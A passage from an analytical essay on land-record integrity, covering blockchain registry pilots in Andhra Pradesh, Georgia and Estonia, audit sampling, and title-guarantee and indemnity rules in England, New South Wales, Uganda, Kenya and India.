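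Personal details are safer in an ordinary database, with only their hashes in the log. A name is easy to recover from a plain hash, because someone could hash every name on the village voter list until one matched. The registry should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it. If the registry later erases the record and the random number, the hash no longer identifies anyone in practice.

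After such an erasure, though, nobody can prove what the record contained. The office should hash phone and identity numbers separately from the ownership details, so that it can delete the numbers and keep the ownership details.

### Andhra Pradesh's pilot

On 23 July 2026 Andhra Pradesh launched a blockchain for land records, a use of the technology that India's Supreme Court had suggested the year before. The pilot covers 137,763 parcels in 89 villages that the state has re-surveyed (Ilyas, *AP Launches Blockchain-Based Mee Bhoomi For Safety of Land Records*, 2026). The National Informatics Centre built the platform on Hyperledger Fabric, software for private blockchains (The New Indian Express, *Andhra Pradesh government to launch ‘Mee Bhoomi-Blockhain’ for management of land records*, 2026).

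Surveyors create a blockchain ID for each newly mapped parcel, and revenue staff then add the land record. *Demonstration of Property Stack Project to Spl. CS & CCLA* (Sowpati, 2026) describes software that checks a record against a hash on the blockchain server each time the record is read or changed. The demonstration also included corrections to areas and identity numbers, so the designers planned for mistakes. According to NIC's magazine, Informatics, staff can add to the fields of the record of rights but not overwrite them. The system therefore seems to store details from the records as well as hashes. These accounts don't specify whether the details are encrypted, and none mentions anyone outside the government receiving the root.

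The state's main complaint about its old system was that the revenue, survey and registration departments kept separate records that disagreed. Sharing one record should help, but an ordinary shared database would do the same. *Andhra Pradesh’s land reforms* (Brahmaji, 2026) lists outdated surveys, inaccurate records and overlapping claims among the state's long-standing problems, so starting with re-surveyed villages is sensible. A farmer whose name had already vanished from the record, as happened in Chatterjeepuram, would gain nothing from a secure copy of the faulty entry.

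The speed of the state's mutations is more worrying. Informatics reported in July 2025 that registration triggers a mutation that finishes "in seconds without manual intervention". If that also applies in the pilot, a forged sale could enter the permanent history before the owner could object.

Sowpati (2026), in *Demo on Property Stack Project*, reports that the state first asked for a much smaller trial, in five villages, after a demonstration in April. At the July launch, Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu told officials to monitor the system for two months, set up a grievance cell and make the system available across the state from November. No evaluation seems to have appeared by early December, and there are no clear reports that the statewide system has started. Two months would be long enough to find many software faults but too short to learn how many owners have wrong entries,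 because owners often discover errors only when they try to sell.

### Georgia and Estonia

Georgia keeps its land records in a central database and has written hashes of them to a blockchain since 2016. An owner receives a digital certificate, and the registry publishes the certificate's hash on the Bitcoin blockchain, which nobody in the Georgian government controls. This meets the need for an outside copy much better than a private blockchain does. The resulting timestamp proves that the certificate existed at a certain time and has not changed since. It would prove the same about a certificate issued after an official registered the wrong person. The website of Exonum, the product that the company Bitfury supplied for the project, is therefore wrong to claim that the timestamp lets people "prove their legitimate ownership".

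The registry had published 1.5 million titles this way by 2018, according to U4SSC's *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*. The publication also credits the system with cutting operating costs by 90% and registration time from three days to ten minutes. It is hard to see how hashing could have done this, because Exonum itself says Georgia left its registration process intact and added a timestamp to it.

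*Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, gives a better explanation. Georgia began rebuilding its registry in 2004, with new laws, digital maps, simpler procedures and official fees for fast service in place of bribes. The country's score on an international corruption index improved mostly before 2016 and then levelled off, though that index covers far more than land. U4 also cites a 2019 study that found no sign that anyone had compared other technologies before the pilot or evaluated the pilot's costs or efficiency. By 2022, no cases of officials altering data before hashing it had come to light, but a hash could not have exposed such changes.

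Estonia's system is older and attracts less publicity. Since 2012 the government has used KSI, made by the company Guardtime, to protect several state registries, including the property register. The records stay in the registries, which send only hashes. KSI combines the hashes from all its users into a Merkle tree every second and links the roots in a chain. Guardtime has also printed codes from the chain in newspapers such as the Financial Times, so anyone with an old copy can check the chain against them. Konashevych and Poblet note that Estonia's separate experiment with blockchain notarisation, announced in 2016 with the company BitNation, had no legal force.

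Of these three designs, Estonia's best fits a land registry's needs, because it keeps personal data out of the chain and lets outsiders keep copies of the published code. But there does not seem to be an independent study of how many alterations it has exposed, or whether any Estonian landowner has used it to win a case.

### Checking the log against the land

Finding false entries takes a random audit of the kind described earlier. The number of entries the auditors need to check is roughly:

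**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here p is the expected share of wrong entries, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If a state expects 2% of entries to be wrong and wants to be accurate to within half a percentage point, it needs to check a sample of 3,012 entries. For large registers, the size of the register hardly affects the sample needed. If a two-person team can check four parcels a day, ten teams would finish in about 75 working days.

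A smaller audit can be falsely reassuring. If auditors check 600 entries and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. In Karnataka, where some 700,000 mutations a year need notice, that rate would mean about 3,500 wrong entries a year.

The registry should publish the root before the auditors draw their sample by public lottery. If an official then altered the chosen entries before the auditors arrived, the log would contain those changes.

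The registry should publish the error rate from each audit and, for each type of mutation and software version, how many entries officials or courts later reversed. A low reversal rate could mean that the entries are good or that few people manage to appeal, so it should also publish how many applications were received, were rejected and are still waiting.

Courts should be able to see the complete log in a dispute. Researchers could usually work with a copy with codes in place of names, and get the names under a confidentiality agreement when they need to visit owners. In Andhra Pradesh, the activist says that tenants disappear from the record whenever someone updates the owner's details. Researchers could check this by counting the tenants' names that vanished in the same minute as an update.

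## Should an automated record be conclusive, and who pays when it is wrong?

Kavitha can learn from a log how she lost her entry, but by then somebody else may have paid for the field. Suppose the man whose name replaced hers was part of the fraud, and her cousin doesn't call until August. In July the man sells the two acres for 4 million rupees to a family that has checked Bhoomi and found him listed as the holder, then disappears with the money. Kavitha and the family are both innocent, but only one of them can have the land.

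| Rule | Who has the field | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Presumptive title | Kavitha | The family, unless it can find the seller |
| Conclusive title with indemnity | Usually the family | The state or a fund, which pays Kavitha |
| Conclusive title without indemnity | The family | Kavitha, unless she can find the forgers |

India now uses the first rule. It protects Kavitha, but the family loses its savings even though it checked the official record. Under the second rule, everyone who uses the register shares the cost through fees or taxes.

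The third rule would be especially dangerous with software like Karnataka's. The program could replace Kavitha's name on the eighth night, and she would lose ownership as soon as an innocent buyer relied on the new entry and registered. No official would have examined the sale, and only the forgers would owe her anything.

### Correction and compensation in England

English law decides separately who gets the land and who gets money. Schedule 4 of the Land Registration Act 2002 covers corrections. If the registered owner is in possession, a court cannot correct a mistake in a way that harms their title unless they consent, they helped cause the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or leaving it uncorrected would be unjust. If the owner is not in possession, the court must normally make the correction. Under these rules, the family would probably keep Kavitha's field if they had moved in,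 and lose it if her cousin was still farming there.

The person who loses can then claim an indemnity. *Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 8* (2002) covers loss from a correction, a mistake that stays on the register, or a mistake in an official search or copy. The claimant does not have to prove that the registry was careless, and it makes no difference whether a clerk or a program made the mistake. This protection matters more as the registry automates. HM Land Registry (2026) reports that it received more than 22 million requests for guaranteed information in 2025–26 and answered about 90% of them automatically.

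Under the guarantee, claimants get nothing if their own fraud contributed to the loss or their carelessness was the whole cause, and less if carelessness was part of the cause. They usually need the registrar's consent before incurring legal costs. They have six years to claim from when they knew, or should have known, that they had a claim.

The cap on payments favours buyers over original owners when prices rise. Suppose a forger transfers a house worth £200,000, and it is worth £350,000 by the time the fraud is discovered. A buyer who loses the house because the register is corrected can claim up to £350,000. If the buyer keeps the house, the original owner can claim only up to £200,000, its value when the mistake was made, plus any interest.

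Even an innocent claimant may have to fight for payment. Swift 1st, a lender, held a mortgage that turned out to be forged. The registry cancelled the mortgage and refused an indemnity, arguing that this was not a rectification because a lender loses nothing when a worthless mortgage is removed. Solicitors Journal's *Faith and understanding* reports that the High Court awarded Swift a full indemnity, because the Act treats honest victims as if the document had not been forged. The Court of Appeal agreed. Walker Morris, a law firm, wrote that such payments had previously been so hard to obtain that the guarantee was "a somewhat empty promise".

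Fraud currently costs the scheme very little. In 2024–25 it made four payments for fraud and forgery, totalling £398,964, according to the trade publication Today's Conveyancer. The registry received 4.4 million applications that year and identified 86 as fraudulent (HM Land Registry, *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales*, 2025). The payments therefore come to about nine pence per application. Some of the payments were for frauds from earlier years. The total leaves out compensation for the registry's own mistakes, so the whole guarantee costs more.

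The low cost also depends on stopping frauds early. In 2025–26 the registry cancelled suspect applications against property worth about £60 million. If a tenth of that, by value, had been fraudulent and gone through, the losses could have reached £6 million, fifteen times the previous year's fraud payments. The registry also reports an 11.7% improvement in the quality of new entries, against a target of 5%, but that doesn't show how many entries are still wrong.

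### The assurance fund in New South Wales

Australian states have similar guarantees. In New South Wales, the Torrens Assurance Fund compensates people who lose land through fraud or an error in the register. It does not cover any part of a loss that the claimant caused or could have limited, or that a solicitor's or conveyancer's professional insurance covers. It also excludes errors in measuring land, so it might not compensate a family in Basingh Munda's position, with half an acre missing from its record.

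The state also requires mortgage lenders to take reasonable steps to check who is borrowing. If a lender doesn't and the borrower is an impostor, the registrar can cancel the mortgage. This is a sensible exception to conclusive title, because the lender can check the borrower's identity before lending, while the owner may not know that anyone has applied for a loan.

### Uganda's 50 billion shilling mistake

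Uganda also has a Torrens-style register, and one duplicate title has cost its government far more than England paid out for fraud in a year. In 2011 Henley Property Developers wanted about 306 acres in Mukono district for a business park. The land office gave the company three official search results, all naming the seller as the owner. The company agreed to pay about 6.1 billion shillings and became the registered owner in May 2013.

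Three years later the registry found that the land lay inside an 882-acre estate belonging to the Sugar Corporation of Uganda. The corporation's title dated from 2007, and the registry had issued the seller's title to the same land in 2011. The registry cancelled Henley's title in September 2016. Henley sued the government, and in 2021 the High Court awarded the company 50 billion shillings, then about $14 million.

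The government appealed. In *Attorney General v Henley Property Developers Ltd*, Justice Gashirabake held that under the Torrens system "the register is everything", so a buyer who relies on false information from the registry can claim even if the registrar was not negligent. The other two judges agreed. The Supreme Court of Uganda upheld that decision in *Attorney General v Henley Property Developers Limited* (2024) and has since refused to reopen the case.

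The 50 billion shillings does not include interest. The High Court added 15% a year from the date the company sued, and the Court of Appeal found this reasonable. If the interest is simple and the government had paid nothing by the end of 2026, it would owe about 75 billion shillings in interest on top of the original award.

The judges held that searching the register was enough, though the government had a fair argument that Henley should have been more careful. Henley had visited the land and seen sugar cane growing there, but accepted the seller's promise to have it removed. There were also squatters, and by the time Henley registered, one of the sellers had already sued to evict the sugar corporation. An English court could have reduced the payment for lack of proper care. Kenya's Supreme Court would probably have been stricter still, since it expected Torino Enterprises to ask about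 the military installations on its land.

The size of the award is easier to defend. It was about eight times the price, but the government's own valuer had valued the land at 40.4 billion shillings in 2017, and the company's valuers at 55 and then 75 billion. Kavitha would also need the current value of her field to buy a similar one.

Sanyu FM's *Court Rejects Government Bid to Reopen UGX50bn Land Matter* reports that Justice Madrama acknowledged the cost to taxpayers but said they would face an even greater risk if the registry could issue competing titles and escape liability. The court also said the government should have brought the sellers into the original trial if it blamed them. Bringing sellers in is good practice for any guarantee, because the state is better placed than a buyer to pursue them.

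Other owners in Uganda may find it harder to get compensation. The Registration of Titles Act (Ministry of Lands, Housing and Urban Development, *RTA Chapter 240*, 2024) generally allows six years to sue, counted from when the owner loses the land rather than when they discover the loss. Kavitha could run out of time before she knew anything was wrong. The Act also rules out government compensation where the same land appears in two or more original grants, even though a buyer has little chance of spotting such an error.

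Total compensation could be large. Kimathi and Muhoozi (2026), in *MPs call for prosecution of individuals involved in land title forgery*, report that a parliamentary committee found 2,876 overlapping titles in Mukono alone. Most of these plots are probably much smaller than Henley's, and some overlaps may cover only a strip along a boundary. But if payments averaged a hypothetical 100 million shillings per title, the total would be about 288 billion, almost six times the original Henley award.

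### Kenya's promise on paper

Kenya's Land Registration Act of 2012 provides an indemnity for people who suffer damage from a correction to the register or an error in a certified copy, unless they caused or substantially contributed to the damage through fraud or negligence. Kenyan writers are still asking for a remedy that buyers can use. Evance, in *Land fraud an existential risk to financial institutions and economic growth*, objects that innocent buyers are left to chase fraudsters for a refund.

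The Standard's *Land fraud in Kenya and prophetic task of 'due diligence'* proposes a government compensation fund and cites Australia's guarantee as a model. It discusses a dispute that the banker James Mwangi lost to the Magugu family. By its account, both sides had searched the same government records and believed their titles were genuine. The writer argues that the state cannot demand more care from buyers than its own registry takes.

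One obstacle is that Kenyan courts treat an illegally granted title, like Dina Management's, as worthless from the start. The government could argue, as England's registry did against Swift, that removing such a title causes no loss. England's Act has a clause that rules out this argument for honest victims of forgery, and Kenya could add a similar one for honest buyers of unlawfully granted public land. Without it, a new fund could fail to cover the buyers it was meant to help.

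### India's titling laws

The argument for conclusive title in India is strong. A buyer could check one entry instead of thirty years of deeds, and a bank could lend without paying a lawyer to trace them. Conclusive title would also reduce lawsuits over old sales.

Andhra Pradesh passed a land titling act in 2022 that was meant to make entries in its title register conclusive evidence. Title Registration Officers were to control the entries. Lawyers boycotted the courts in protest, partly because the act barred ordinary civil suits over titles. The party that won the 2024 election had campaigned against the act, and the repeal took effect on 31 July that year.

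The new government argued that an owner would struggle to undo a wrong entry. Brahmaji reports that the government also objected to the lack of an independent dispute officer and an appeal tribunal. A model law from NITI Aayog, the central government's policy institute, provides for both. These objections are serious, but the government's complaint that officers' scrutiny could delay sales is weaker, because an entry that is hard to undo needs more checking beforehand.

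Even the model law might not protect absent owners well. It gives people three years from the publication of a title to object, far more than Karnataka's seven days, but the extra time does not make a notice addressed to a dead ancestor more likely to reach the heirs. Moving disputes from courts to tribunals could settle them faster, but the tribunals would need judges who are independent of the department that made the entries. They would also need enough staff, since Karnataka's revenue courts are slow even though they specialise in land.

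Maharashtra is considering its own titling bill, which Shinde discussed in October 2026. The state's satbara extract, its record of rights for farmland, shows who is in possession. To create a conclusive register, the state would have to decide who owns the land in millions of these entries, and the hardest cases would be those where one family farms land that another owns.

In *Samiullah*, the Supreme Court of India called for a study of conclusive title and suggested that blockchain could bring registration and ownership closer together. It recognised that this would mean revising several central laws, including the Transfer of Property Act and the Registration Act. But the gaps in Bihar's records, which helped persuade the court to strike down the state's rule on sales, are also a strong reason not to make those records conclusive yet. In many Bihar villages, the records still name owners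 who died decades ago, and making the records conclusive would treat those people as the legal owners.

The accuracy of the records also determines whether a guarantee is affordable. Suppose Karnataka charged a levy on each of the roughly 700,000 mutations a year that need notice. If ten owners a year lost land worth 4 million rupees each, a levy of 57 rupees would cover them. But if 0.5% of these mutations were wrong and one in ten errors cost an owner 4 million rupees, the levy would have to be 2,000 rupees to cover 350 claims a year. These loss rates are invented, and only an audit could supply real ones.

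A state could instead make titles conclusive in stages. In England, the registry can give someone with weak documents a "possessory" title, which doesn't guarantee against older claims. After twelve years, an owner still in possession can usually upgrade to a full title, and anyone who loses a valid claim through the upgrade can seek an indemnity. An Indian state could start with villages that it has re-surveyed and audited, and leave out disputed plots and inheritances. I would apply a stricter rule to changes that software approves on its own. Such an entry should not become conclusive against an owner unless the registry can prove that its notice reached her.

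### Who pays when software or a contractor is at fault?

Kavitha has no contract with the company that wrote the registry's software. To win a lawsuit against it, she would have to prove a fault in code she has never seen and persuade a court that the company owed her a duty of care. The state chose the system and requires people to use it, so the state should pay her first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

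| What went wrong | Whom the state could pursue |
|---|---|
| The software worked as ordered but let a forgery through | The forger |
| A data-entry firm mistyped an area | The firm, if its contract covers errors |
| The program did not follow the state's specification | The software supplier |
| An operator changed an entry for a bribe | The operator, the person who paid, and an employer that left logins unprotected |
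| An officer made an honest mistake | Usually nobody, though the officer may need training or discipline |

The first row describes Kavitha's case. The software did what the state had asked, so the supplier did nothing wrong. A contract could still require suppliers to carry insurance, keep logs and repay the state for losses that their faults cause. Recovering that money can be slow. The British government had paid hundreds of millions of pounds to Horizon's victims when Fujitsu's share was still undecided.

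Land laws commonly protect acts done in good faith, but they differ in whom they protect. Uganda's Act shields the registrar and staff from lawsuits over honest mistakes, while other sections let the owner sue the government. In Pakistan's Punjab, the 2017 Act shields the Authority as well as its staff and offers no compensation. Uganda's approach is much better for owners because they can still be compensated, while clerks are protected from ruinous lawsuits.

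Some Ugandan politicians want to remove part of that protection. Uganda Online's *MPs Push for Urgent Reforms to Combat Fraudulent Land Titling in Uganda* (2026) reports that Boniface Okot, an MP, proposed amending section 159 of the Act so that land officers who are at fault, rather than taxpayers, pay for their mistakes. The Standard's article proposes similar liability for Kenyan registrars who help fraudsters or negligently let a fraud through.

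This could not replace a state guarantee, though it is easy to see why taxpayers would like it. On a hypothetical salary of 2 million shillings a month, an officer would need more than 2,000 years to pay the Henley award. Section 159 also protects only honest acts, so corrupt officers can already be sued. The amendment would mainly affect honest but careless officers, who might refuse every difficult application or send it to a superior. When software approves a mutation, there may be no officer to hold liable.

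Where officers are corrupt, the more immediate problem is enforcement. At one Ugandan land office, officials told MPs that they reported everyone who submitted a forged title and had found more than 300 such titles. The police liaison officer denied having that many cases, and the committee's chairperson asked why the office had handed over only 48 exhibits since 2022. allAfrica's *Govt Suspends Special Certificates of Title Over Land Fraud Concerns* (2026) reports that the lands ministry has promised to discipline officials who misused replacement titles. An officer can bear a penalty such as dismissal or an order to repay a bribe, but someone first has to investigate who made the entry.
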